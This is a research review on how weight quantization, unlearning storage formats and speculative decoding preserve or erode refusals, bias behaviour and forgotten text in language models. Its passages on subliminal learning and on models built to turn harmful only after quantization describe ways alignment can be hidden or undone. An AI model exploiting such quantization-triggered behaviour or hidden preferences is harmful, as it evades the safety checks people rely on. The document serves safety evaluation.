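Twagirayezu and Mitra tested how quantization affects refusals in medicine, using GPTQ with groups of 128 weights and Wikipedia text for calibration. They gave five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 450 harmful requests from MedSafetyBench and identified refusals by keywords. Meditron-7B had the largest relative loss at 4 bits, 28.3%, but it refused few requests even at 16 bits. Its refusal rate fell from 10.2% to 7.3%, or about 13 fewer refusals, which could be chance. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell by more percentage points, from 37.3% to 30.7%, while Llama 3.1 8B refused slightly more often than at 16 bits. Refusal rates at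 16 bits ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across the models, a much larger difference than any effect of quantization.

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared several behaviours of one model, Qwen3-4B, using 300 prompts for each. At INT4, its rate of compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.7% to 53.7% on DeceptionBench, and its rate of compliance with unsafe requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0% on SORRY-Bench. With samples of this size, the first increase is probably real, but the second could be chance. AWQ raised the DeceptionBench rate by 2.7 points and lowered the SORRY-Bench rate by 3.7 points.

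Quantization hardly changed Qwen3-4B's truthfulness score on TruthfulQA, which was 51.5% at 16 bits and 51.9% at INT4. However, the model ranks prepared answers in this test, so the test can miss errors that appear only when the model writes its own.

Few experiments measure preference-tuned quality directly. The closest result in *Jagged Robustness* comes from ordinary requests by real users. At INT4, the share of answers that a judge model considered successful fell from 66.0% to 57.7%, compared with a drop of only one point on a set of carefully specified instructions. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that vague or subjective requests are more sensitive to quantization, though they did not isolate vagueness from other differences between the two sets.

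### Random flips or a shift towards compliance?

A fall in the refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that rounding favours compliance. Suppose it flips every decision with the same probability q, whether the model had refused or complied. A refusal rate r then becomes

r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q = r + q(1 − 2r).

If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of its decisions flip at random (q = 5%), its refusal rate falls to 90.5%, because it has many more refusals than compliant answers to flip. The same flips would raise the refusal rate of a model that started at 30%.

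If q is at most one half, random flips of this kind move a rate towards 50% but never past it, so a rate that crosses 50% or moves away from it is rough evidence of a directional shift. The GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B lost 68 points, so it must have ended at 32% or below. Its AWQ version and the GPTQ version of Phi-2 must also have ended below 50%. Qwen2.5-7B moved away from 50% on the medical requests, and Qwen3-4B's deception rate crossed it. These changes are shifts towards compliance, although the two Qwen results are not far outside sampling error.

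Random flips could explain some of the smaller losses. If Mistral 7B had initially refused 95% of prompts, flips on 14% to 18% of prompts would be enough to produce the losses in the table. Counting the flips in each direction would show whether this happened. Larsen found that some labels change even between identical runs, so a comparison also needs a baseline without quantization.

Rounding affects some prompts more than others. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 tests of social bias. Quantized models changed 10% to 20% of the answers the original models had been most uncertain about, but usually fewer than 2% of the most certain ones. On some tests, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score showed no significant change.

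Overall bias scores changed significantly in 11.4% of comparisons after correction for multiple testing, and the changes were about as likely to be improvements as deteriorations. This is the strongest evidence for the view that quantization mostly adds noise. The 21% estimate is probably too high, because it comes from open-ended answers labelled by a safety classifier that the researchers found over-reported changes on some of their tests.

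Changes in bias can harm particular groups even when they balance out overall. In one 4-bit version of Qwen2.5 0.5B, biased answers about men increased by 18.6%, while in a version of Qwen2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 14.1%. These are the most extreme results from many comparisons, so chance probably exaggerates them.

### Bias and the ability to say "unknown"

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, argue that the noise has a consistent direction. They used 12,148 questions from BBQ, a bias test, about short stories that leave out the information needed to answer. For example, a story might involve an older and a younger person but not identify which one struggled with a phone, so the correct answer is "unknown". They quantized the weights of three models in groups of 64 and asked every question five times at temperature 0.3.

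The table shows how many questions gained at least one stereotyped answer, out of those that had none at 16 bits.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |

These figures overstate the net harm, because a question that drew no stereotyped answers before quantization can only get worse. Questions that had almost always drawn a stereotyped answer improved at 3 bits, with the rate falling from 95.8% to 70.6%. The overall rate still rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, because far more questions had started out unbiased.

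At 3 bits, the average share of "unknown" answers in Rath and Maliakkal's tests fell by 13.3 points, from 76.4% to 63.1%. Stereotyped answers rose by 6.7 points, so answers that go against the stereotype must have risen by the other 6.6. On average, the models seem to have lost some of their ability to withhold judgment and then guessed about equally in both directions, though individual models may have leaned one way. This is a simpler explanation than Rath and Maliakkal's, which is that the models fall back on stereotypes from their original training.

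Abstention can also hide bias. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) reports that models with fewer biased answers on BBQ often abstained more. When the researchers forced models to choose between the people in the story, the pattern of bias remained largely stable at INT4. Quantization may therefore change how biased a model seems mainly by changing how often it answers "unknown".

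### Open-ended answers below three bits

Part of Ferrara's benchmark asks models to continue 160 articles that open with a stereotype. This shows how they respond when asked to elaborate on one, which multiple-choice tests don't. At 16 bits, Qwen3.6-27B challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers and Gemma-4-31B in 63.4%. In versions quantized to between 8.5 and 4.0 measured bits per weight, this rate fell by no more than 1.1 percentage points, and in one version it rose by 4.4.

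At 2.8 bits and below, the rate fell sharply. The table gives changes from 16 bits in percentage points. Bonsai-27B's developer trained it from Qwen3.6-27B to work at 1 bit, so its changes reflect retraining as well as low precision.

| Version | Bits per weight | Rebuttals, all answers | Rebuttals, answers that continue the article | Endorsements, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.79 | −24.8 | −3.0 | −0.1 |
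| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.27 | −53.7 | −19.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.22 | −27.6 | −27.5 | +16.9 |
| Bonsai-27B | 1.13 | −28.4 | −25.0 | +20.4 |

The Qwen versions lost many of their rebuttals because they repeated the opening and then stopped, which happened in 26% of answers at 2.79 bits and 53% at 2.27 bits. Gemma and Bonsai usually kept writing and endorsed the stereotype more often. A second judge model gave a similar result for Bonsai but put Gemma's increase at only 5.0 points.

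Random flips don't explain the increase in endorsements. Bonsai endorsed the stereotype on 61 prompts where the 16-bit Qwen never had, and the reverse was true on only six. For Gemma, the figures were 42 and zero. At 5.2 bits, Qwen gained endorsements on eight prompts and lost them on six, which is consistent with random variation.

Ferrara tested nothing between 2.8 and 4.0 bits. Rath and Maliakkal's "3-bit" models probably fall in this gap, at about 3.5 bits per weight counting the scale and offset stored for each group. Their results suggest that some models deteriorate at this precision, although their models were much smaller than Ferrara's.

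### What holds at eight bits

Results at 8 bits are much more consistent. Kadadekar found that refusal rates changed by at most 2.6 points across four models in the 8-bit GGUF format. Meditron-7B's refusal rate on the medical requests fell from 10.2% to 10.0%. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, 8-bit rounding significantly changed about 2% of overall bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the various 4-bit methods.

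Two results may be exceptions. Qwen3-4B's deception score rose by 4.3 points at INT8, but with 300 prompts a change of that size could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-7B's score on emergency medical conversations fell from 28.9% to 26.2%, but the test included only 19 conversations.

These results apply to rounding the weights. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* reports that approximating the activations, including by quantization, weakened safety in all ten models it covers. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou's *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tests quantization of the key-value cache in 11 models and reports no bit width that was safe for all of them. The bit width at which refusals collapsed differed by up to four bits between model families.

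### Do quality scores predict safety?

Kadadekar's table shows the risk of skipping safety tests when a quantized model still performs well, since all seven versions in it would pass a check that allowed a two-point drop in BERTScore. The eight-point increase for Llama 3.2 1B is also a reason to doubt the score itself. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much, so BERTScore may reflect a change in style or length.

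Kadadekar also compared every quality measure with every safety measure across the formats of each model. In all 36 pairings, higher quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others. We should expect this if quality and safety are unrelated, because if each of the six models were equally likely to go in either direction, all six would agree in a given pairing only about 3% of the time. The result therefore shows that quality is an unreliable guide to safety, but it doesn't show that the relationship truly reverses between models.

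Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, is no better as a guide. In Rath and Maliakkal's 3-bit versions, it rose by 27.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and only 10.2% for Mistral-7B, yet the share of questions on which Mistral developed new stereotyped answers was almost three times Qwen's. At 4 bits, perplexity rose by 2.8% to 10.5%, depending on the model. Xu and colleagues found that quantizing the key-value cache removed 15.2% of Mistral-7B's refusals but raised its perplexity by only 3%.

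Accuracy can be equally misleading. Twagirayezu and Mitra point out that Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.7% of its accuracy on MedMCQA, a broad medical exam, but 17.8% of its refusals. They call it the model with the most robust accuracy, though Meditron-7B's accuracy on the same exam didn't change in their own results. Meditron's stability isn't very informative, because it scored exactly 50% at every precision on a test with two equally common answers, as a model would if it always gave the same answer.

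Safety tests can miss behaviour that quantization changes. The 2.79-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B passed Ferrara's checks of refusals and multiple-choice bias, but a quarter of its article continuations were just repetition. Bonsai still refused 98.8% of directly harmful requests.

Kadadekar found a better warning sign in the wording of refusals. Versions that refused less also tended to begin their refusals in more varied ways. An index based on four such features flagged all ten of the riskiest versions and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized versions. But Kadadekar chose the index's weights and thresholds using the same models. The index also still requires answers to harmful prompts, so it mainly saves the work of judging them.

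### Why published results disagree

Model size only partly explains the disagreement. Ferrara's 27- and 31-billion-parameter models held up well at 4 bits, and Kadadekar's worst results came from a 1-billion-parameter model. But Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B differed threefold on BBQ despite their similar size.

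The choice of judge can change both a model's safety score and the apparent effect of quantization. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the 16-bit Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7% of SORRY-Bench requests, and INT4 quantization raised that by 4.3 points. With the benchmark's own judge and a larger set of prompts, the same 16-bit model fulfilled 35.9%, and INT4 raised that by 8.2 points.

Incoherent answers make the scores harder to interpret, because a judge that treats nonsense as safe will underestimate the harm from quantization, and one that treats any non-refusal as unsafe will overestimate it. In Agnihotri and colleagues' test of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the judge counted as fulfilled rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at INT4, while the share of highly repetitive answers rose from 3% to 42%. When asked for an insult, the model kept repeating sentences about "insinuating"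 that contained neither an insult nor a clear refusal. Ferrara found a similar problem with one judge, which had labelled 134 repeated article openings as endorsements before a rule excluded them.

Quantized versions of a model also differ in their calibration data and rounding errors. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports weaker safety with every method it covers, even when the calibration data was harmless, and proposes a repair. Kaya's *Is 4-bit quantization more than noise to a chat model's safety behaviour?* (2026), as Ferrara summarises it, traces changes in refusals to the specific rounding error at a given bit width. If so, two 4-bit versions of the same model could behave differently, and a safety result for one would not automatically apply to the other.

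## Why can rounding the weights reverse or amplify what fine-tuning added?

Quantization can undo part of what fine-tuning added. Fine-tuning changes most weights by less than the gap between allowed values, so the old and new weights round to the same number. This is the usual explanation for the loss, but the combined effect of small changes across many weights can survive even coarse rounding. These changes are most likely to be lost when the training software has confined them to weights near zero. Even when almost all of a change survives, rounding errors in the rest of the model can strengthen or weaken the behaviour it produces.

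### Forgotten text that returned at 4 bits

The usual explanation comes from research on machine unlearning, a type of fine-tuning meant to make a model forget particular training data, such as copyrighted books or private records. Training lowers the probability of the unwanted text, usually with a second objective that preserves what the model knows about other text. To limit wider damage, researchers keep the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at about 0.00001 or lower. The peak learning rate in Llama 3 8B's original training was 0.0003.

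In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied six unlearning methods to models that had learned a set of BBC articles or the Harry Potter novels, then quantized the resulting models. One test gives a model the start of a passage and scores, from 0 to 100, how closely its continuation matches the real text. The table shows this verbatim score for a method that treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer while continuing to train on other text.

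| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, before unlearning | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 |
| News, after unlearning | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 |
| Books, before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Books, after unlearning | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

A model trained without the news articles scored 18.5 at 4 bits, so guessing alone does not explain the 33.2. Across the methods that tried to preserve other knowledge, models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

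Zhang and colleagues explain this with a group of weights whose largest value is 200. The allowed values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.56 apart at 8 bits. At 4 bits, everything between −12.5 and 12.5 therefore rounds to zero. The researchers conclude that a change must exceed 12.5 to show up at 4 bits but only 0.78 at 8 bits. Unlearning changes weights very little, so the quantized unlearned model ends up almost identical to the quantized original, which still retains the text.

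*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) seemed to confirm this by comparing a model's weights before and after unlearning. The average change was 0.00003, while the 4-bit rounding step for the whole model was 0.268. More than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value before and after.

### Why small changes can survive

A weight rounds to a different value when it crosses the nearest rounding boundary, so a weight already close to a boundary can round differently after a change much smaller than half a step.

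If a group of weights runs from −0.1 to 0.1, its 16 allowed values at 4 bits are 0.0133 apart. When fine-tuning raises every weight by 0.0001, only the weights less than 0.0001 below a rounding boundary cross it, about 0.75% of them. But each weight that crosses moves by a full 0.0133. The average change after rounding is therefore 0.0075 × 0.0133 = 0.0001, the same as before rounding.

In general, a change δ smaller than the step s crosses a boundary with probability δ/s, so the expected change after rounding is s × δ/s = δ. Yuan and Yuan (2026) prove this in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, and also prove that the variance is sδ − δ². The result for a single weight is very noisy, with a standard deviation in the example of 0.00115, more than 11 times the change itself. But when many weights push the output in the same direction,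 the total change grows in proportion to the number of weights, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. The noise is about 12% of the total change over 10,000 weights and about 1.2% over a million.

This assumes that the weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, and that their positions are unrelated to each other and to the changes that fine-tuning makes. It also assumes that the allowed values stay the same, which fails if fine-tuning alters the largest weight in a group. Finally, it assumes that the effect depends on many weights that each contribute a little. Yuan and Yuan treat the even spread as a simplifying assumption, and real weights satisfy it only approximately.

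Mishra and Mehreen's overlap figures can't show whether the change survived. With an average weight change of 0.00003 and a rounding step of 0.268, only about 0.01% of weights should cross a rounding boundary even if the change survives on average. The overlap was also about 99% at 8 bits, where Zhang and colleagues found that unwanted text generally stays forgotten.

A better measure compares the change before rounding, ΔW, with the change after rounding, ΔQ:

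ρ = (ΔQ · ΔW) / ‖ΔW‖².

ρ is 1 if the whole change survives rounding along its original direction and 0 if none of it does. Yuan and Yuan calculated ρ for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after unlearning with a training method that carries rounding errors forward so that small steps accumulate. With a simple 4-bit integer format and groups of 64 weights, 51.7% of the groups rounded to the same values before and after unlearning. Even so, ρ was 0.993, because jumps of a full rounding step in other groups made up for the changes that disappeared.

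### Weights that training never moved

If small changes can survive 4-bit rounding, something else must explain why the forgotten text returned. Yuan and Yuan trace much of the problem to the number format that unlearning software uses to store weights during training.

Training software often stores the weights in BF16, where adding a small number to a much larger one can leave the larger one unchanged. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a training step of 0.00001 has no effect. After 500 such steps in the same direction, the weight should have moved by 0.005, but it hasn't moved at all. Near 0.003, the values are only 0.000015 apart, so the same step moves the weight to the next one. At a learning rate of 0.00001, most weights above roughly 0.0039 don't change.

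Standard mixed-precision training avoids this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. Yuan and Yuan examined seven public unlearning repositories and found that five store weights only in BF16 by default on a single processor. The code from Zhang and colleagues' experiments left 82.9% of weights unchanged, and OpenUnlearning, another popular package, left 88% to 95% unchanged. Mishra and Mehreen had reported that 82.98% of weights were identical before and after unlearning, which probably has the same cause. OpenUnlearning keeps a 32-bit copy when it runs on several processors, so the same unlearning method may pass a test on one machine and fail it on another.

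About 99% of the weights that moved in the news experiment started within 0.0039 of zero. The survival argument requires weights to be spread evenly between rounding boundaries, and these were not. Some 4-bit formats also have very few values so close to zero. When the largest weight in a group is 0.1, the smallest non-negative values in one version of FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, are 0, 0.0005 and 0.0167. A weight that moves from 0.002 to 0.003 therefore rounds to 0.0005 both times. Even in the simple integer format, ordinary BF16 storage reduced ρ from 0.993 to 0.236 on the 1-billion-parameter model.

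To test whether frozen weights caused the text to return, Yuan and Yuan replaced ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the average is correct. With this method, a step of 0.00001 on a weight near 0.02 has about an 8% chance of moving the weight by 0.00012. They also tried storing the optimizer's running averages, which determine the next step, in 32 bits. The table gives average verbatim scores from three training runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the news articles. The GPTQ version uses one scale for each output channel, so each scale covers many more weights than usual.

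| Weight storage during training | Weights changed | Full precision | FP4 | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, ordinary rounding | 17% | 0.0 | 30.2 | 19.0 |
| Same, with 32-bit running averages | 17% | 0.0 | 28.9 | 21.9 |
| BF16, stochastic rounding | 92% | 0.0 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 32-bit copy | 100% | 0.0 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

By the end of training, all four models assigned the articles such low probability that a privacy test could still single them out. Near-zero verbatim scores after such extreme unlearning might not apply to a normal model, so the researchers also compared models from earlier in training that still remembered a little of the text. Rounding these models' weights to FP4 raised the verbatim score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and 2.1 points with stochastic rounding. When the researchers repeated the training, the increases were 24.3 and 1.9 points.

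### How much frozen weights explain

Yuan and Yuan also prove that a group must round to exactly the same values before and after training if every training step is small enough for BF16 to freeze the larger weights and the range that rounds to zero is wide enough to contain all the others. These conditions held for only 18% to 25% of groups in the simple 4-bit integer format, depending on group size, and for 2.5% in NF4. With groups of 64, 97% of the integer groups rounded to the same values, so the proof covers only a small part of the groups that stayed the same. It doesn't apply to GPTQ, which adjusts weights in response to one another, and for FP4 it shows only that changes near zero remain small.

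In another experiment, the researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter model entirely in 32 bits, without BF16, but allowed only 9.3% of its weights to change. When only the weights closest to zero could change, rounding to FP4 raised the probability of the answers the model had been trained to forget by 26.2 percentage points. When a random selection or the largest weights could change instead, the probability fell slightly. Confining changes to near-zero weights is therefore enough to make the answers return under FP4 in this model.

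On the 7-billion-parameter model, the same restriction reproduced the full GPTQ effect but gave a verbatim score of only 8.0 with FP4, compared with about 30 after ordinary BF16 training. The size of the changes matters too. Raising the learning rate by 40% on the smaller model cut the FP4 recovery from 26.3 to 7.4 points, although 99.7% of the changed weights were still near zero. Stochastic rounding also makes the overall change larger, by 79% in the early-training comparison. This probably isn't the main reason it limits recovery, because the 32-bit copy limited recovery just as well while making the change only 25% larger.

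Quantization with smaller groups brought back much less text. Yuan and Yuan found that GPTQ raised the verbatim score of one of the partly trained news models by 10.1 points with one scale per channel, but by only 2.1 with groups of 128. The privacy test result still changed noticeably with groups of 128. Zhang and colleagues had reported verbatim scores of about 30 with both GPTQ and AWQ, but they did not give their group sizes, so it's hard to tell whether the results conflict.

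Freezing can also affect refusals. Yuan and Yuan fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer unsafe requests with a standard refusal and harmless ones normally. With ordinary BF16 storage, its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 99.0% to 48.3% in FP4 and to 96.7% in NF4. With stochastic rounding, it stayed above 99% in both. The model also refused 98% of safe requests that merely sounded dangerous, so the experiment shows how well a refusal template survives, not how well good judgment about harm does. Freezing may not have caused the refusal losses in released models such as Llama 3.2 1B, because their developers may have kept a 32-bit copy of the weights during training.

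### Competing repairs

Several repairs based on the simple explanation are meant to make the weight changes larger. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to between 0.00005 and 0.0002 and trained only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. For the method in their table above, this reduced the 4-bit verbatim score on the novels from 66.0 to zero. With another unlearning method, this repair also reduced the model's trivia test score from 6.7 to zero, both at full precision and at 4 bits.

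The higher learning rate seems to matter more than which weights are trained. Yuan and Yuan tested a version of this repair on their 1-billion-parameter model. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model still gave the unwanted answers a probability of 28.2% in FP4. Tripling the rate reduced this to 9.2%, and training all the weights at the higher rate reduced it to 5.8% while preserving slightly more of the model's other knowledge. Each result comes from a single run, and the advantage of training all the weights was less clear with a second unlearning method.

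Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, instead use low-rank adapters, which keep the original weight matrix fixed and learn a change to it as the product of two much smaller matrices. They add this product to the original weights before quantizing. They argue that adapters can be trained at learning rates of 0.0001 or more without damaging the rest of the model, so the changes become large enough to survive rounding.

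Their results show some benefits from adapters at 4 bits. For one method on the Harry Potter novels, adapters raised the score for knowledge that the model should keep from 50.2 to 58.1. But the experiment can't show that adapters stop forgotten text from returning, because the text hardly returned without them. Without adapters, the verbatim score at 4 bits was never more than half a point above the score at full precision. Some methods had also barely removed the text to begin with. One lowered the score on the news articles only from 56.9 to 52.2.

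Adapters might still help with frozen weights, because the software adds the whole accumulated change to the original weights in one step. It then rounds to BF16 only once, instead of discarding each small update as it is made. Changes spread over many weights should survive that single rounding on average.

Mishra and Mehreen propose quantization-aware unlearning, which penalizes the model during training whenever its token scores for unwanted text are within 0.5 of the original model's. They reason that a larger gap in scores requires weight changes large enough to cross rounding boundaries. This doesn't follow, since many tiny weight changes can add up to a large gap in scores.

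Their results don't support the repair either. The 4-bit verbatim score on the news articles was 24.4 without the penalty and ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 with it, over ten settings. The original model scored 36.2. At best, the penalty lowered the score by 0.2 points, and it often left more of the text memorized, although the paper claims that it preserves forgetting at 4 bits. A different unlearning method, from *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), did better. Quantizing its model to 4 bits raised the verbatim score on news by 4.7 points, to 5.8, and left the score on books at about 0.9, but the score for knowledge of the news articles rose by 9.4 points.

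Stochastic rounding and a 32-bit copy of the weights have the strongest experimental support, at least for FP4 and for GPTQ with large groups. They can also cause too much forgetting if the learning rate stays the same, because the frozen weights had been limiting the effect of training. In one test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, after a switch to stochastic rounding, the probability of answers the model should have kept fell from 86.4% to 26.1%, even before quantization. Yuan and Yuan recommend checking what share of the trained weights actually moved, then adjusting the storage format and learning rate together. A 40% cutoff for that share correctly predicted whether the answers returned in FP4 in 62 of 67 unlearning runs. Many of these runs were closely related, so the cutoff may work less well elsewhere.

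### When the change survives but the behaviour shifts

Preserving the change in the weights doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, demonstrated this with subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. They prompted a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer pandas and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained two other copies on 7,500 of these lists, none of which mentioned pandas. They trained two control copies on number lists from a model without the preference.

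For comparison, the researchers trained two more copies on ordinary text that mentioned pandas, stopping when the preference was about as strong as in the subliminal copies. They asked every model for its favourite animal in 50 ways and measured the probability of "panda". A model's net strength is its average probability minus the controls' average, divided by the same difference at 16 bits. The table gives averages over two training runs of each kind.

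| Version | Controls | Subliminal copies | Net strength | Explicit copies | Net strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17% | 54% | 1.0 | 51% | 1.0 |
| HQQ, 8 bits | 17% | 57% | 1.1 | 52% | 1.0 |
| HQQ, 4 bits | 17% | 64% | 1.3 | 51% | 1.0 |
| NF4, 4 bits | 18% | 29% | 0.3 | 52% | 1.0 |

HQQ, a quantization method that needs no calibration data, strengthened the subliminal preference at 4 bits, while NF4 removed most of it. Both methods rounded the same layers in groups of 64, and their errors differed in size by only about 4%. More than 99% of the change from fine-tuning survived under both methods (ρ was 0.998 for HQQ and 0.994 for NF4), so the loss of that change can't explain their opposite effects.

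A short calculation shows how this is possible. Let P(W) be the probability of "panda" for weights W, let Δ be the change from fine-tuning, and suppose that rounding adds the same error E to the tuned model and the control. To second order, rounding changes the gap between the two models by

ΔᵀHE,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of P. This term depends on how the error lines up with the fine-tuning change through H, so two errors of the same size can have opposite effects even if Δ survives completely. In practice the tuned and untuned models had similar but not identical errors, so the formula is only a rough guide.

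Masud and Shefa directly tested the effect of how the errors are arranged. They used the errors from a 4-bit HQQ version that also rounded the output layer. That version had raised the net strength to 1.33 in one training run and 1.40 in the other. Reversing the sign of every error lowered the net strength to 0.90, a smaller drop than the formula predicts. They then shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, which kept their sizes the same. Four shuffles produced net strengths from 0.22 to 1.58, a wider range than the difference between HQQ and NF4. Random noise of the same overall size lowered the probability of "panda" in all three trials, by 1 to 22 percentage points.

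Rounding weights that fine-tuning didn't change can also weaken what fine-tuning added. The output layer, which turns the model's internal activity into token scores, was the same in every copy. Rounding only this layer to 3 bits reduced the subliminal copies' probability of "panda" to 41–42%, but left the controls at about 17%.

The effect of rounding was hard to predict from the model's internal activity. Training on the number lists had shifted this activity in a consistent direction, and the shift kept over 93% of its strength under both 4-bit HQQ and random noise of the same size. Yet HQQ made the preference stronger and the noise made it weaker. Nobody had designed these models to react to quantization, but Egashira and colleagues, whom Masud and Shefa cite, showed that people can build models that behave well before quantization and badly after it.

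The explicitly trained copies were more stable when Masud and Shefa rearranged the errors, with net strengths from 0.64 to 1.19. The subliminal copies may have been less stable because their weights changed more, rather than because of their training data. They trained for 342 steps, while the explicit copies needed only 9 to reach the chosen strength. The term ΔᵀHE grows with Δ, so larger weight changes could make a preference of the same strength more sensitive to rounding. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations, and they tested only one harmless preference in one model.

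## Does speculative decoding leave aligned behaviour unchanged?

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one guess its next few tokens. Apart from slight rounding differences, the exact method preserves the large model's refusals and other trained behaviour, even if the small model is badly aligned. Some systems gain more speed by loosening the rule for accepting the small model's guesses, which can let the small model influence the answer. Published tests show that looser rules can lower accuracy and lengthen answers, but those tests did not measure refusals.

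### How the algorithm works

A large model can often check several tokens in little more time than it takes to write one, because moving its weights through memory takes longer than the arithmetic. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) exploits this with two models. A small draft model writes a few tokens, and the large model, called the target, computes its own probabilities at all of those positions in one pass.

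The system then goes through the drafted tokens from left to right. If the draft gave token x a probability of q(x) and the target gives it p(x), the system accepts x with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

Speculative decoding always accepts a drafted token that the target model considers at least as likely as the draft model does. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining drafted tokens and samples a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to 1, where p is the target model's distribution and q is the draft model's. If it accepts every drafted token, it samples one more from the target's distribution. With an 11-billion-parameter translation model and a 77-million-parameter draft model, this made generation 2.6 times as fast at temperature 1 and 3.4 times as fast under greedy decoding.

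A short proof shows that the output follows p exactly. Token x can appear in two ways. The draft may propose it and the system accept it, which happens with probability

q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

Adding this up over all tokens gives the overall chance of acceptance, β. Otherwise the system rejects the drafted token, with probability 1 − β, and may then draw x as the replacement. The positive part of p − q is p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), which adds up to 1 − β over all tokens. Rescaling divides by 1 − β, and the chance of a rejection multiplies by 1 − β, so the two cancel. The total probability of x is

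min(p(x), q(x)) + p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)) = p(x).

The same holds at every position, given the text so far, so the distribution over whole answers is also unchanged. The proof holds however poor the draft model is, even if it picks tokens at random. Here p is the target model's distribution after temperature and truncation, so the method preserves the policy as deployed with those settings, including its faults.

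### A badly aligned draft

Suppose an answer can open only with a refusal or with compliance. The target model refuses with probability 0.9, and a badly aligned draft model with probability 0.3.

When the draft model proposes a refusal, the system always accepts it, because the target's refusal probability (0.9) is higher than the draft's (0.3). Drafted refusals therefore contribute 0.3 to the refusal rate. The draft proposes compliance 70% of the time, and the system accepts this one time in seven (0.1/0.7), which contributes 0.1 to the compliance rate. The system rejects the remaining 0.6 and replaces it with refusals, because refusal is the only option to which the target gives a higher probability than the draft does. The total refusal rate is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, the same as the target's.

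The draft model's poor alignment slows decoding but does not change the output distribution. The system accepts only 40% of the drafted openings, which is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over openings.

Under greedy decoding, the target model's distribution puts all its probability on one token. The system accepts a drafted token only if it matches that token, and otherwise substitutes the target's token. The final text should then be identical to what the target model would generate alone.

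### Rounding and software errors

In practice, speculative decoding does not always produce the same text as ordinary greedy decoding, because checking several tokens together can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore how they are rounded. *SpecPilot* (2026) reports that, where a standard speculative system first departed from ordinary greedy decoding, the log-probabilities of the two competing tokens differed by at most 0.232, so one token was at most about 26% more likely than the other. Running the checking pass at lower precision can change tokens that were not close to a tie.

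A software error can do more damage. If a program drew replacements from p instead of from the positive part of p − q, only 90% of the rejected openings in the example would become refusals, and the refusal rate would fall to 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 84%.

Other errors affect only speed. In *Wire draft_probs into probabilistic draft_model rejection*, bedeks (April 2026) reported that vLLM, a widely used serving system, was not passing the draft's probabilities to its acceptance step, which fell back on a method that works without them. Such a method can still be exact. If it accepts each drafted token with probability p(x) and otherwise picks a different token in proportion to the target's probabilities, the refusal rate in the example stays at 90%, although the method accepts 34% of drafted openings instead of 40%.

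vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* describes two kinds of test for such errors. One checks that samples converge to the target's distribution, and the other checks that greedy outputs match. *SpecPilot* warns that requiring identical outputs would reject sound systems because of rounding, while accuracy tests can miss faulty ones. It instead compares the probability of every token statistically with that of a standard system.

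The guarantee also depends on which model serves as the target. *Medusa* (Cai, Li et al., 2024) replaces the separate draft model with extra output layers that predict several tokens ahead. One version leaves the original weights unchanged, but another fine-tunes them together with the new layers, so even an exact acceptance rule would reproduce the behaviour of the modified model rather than the original.

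### A safety test at temperature zero

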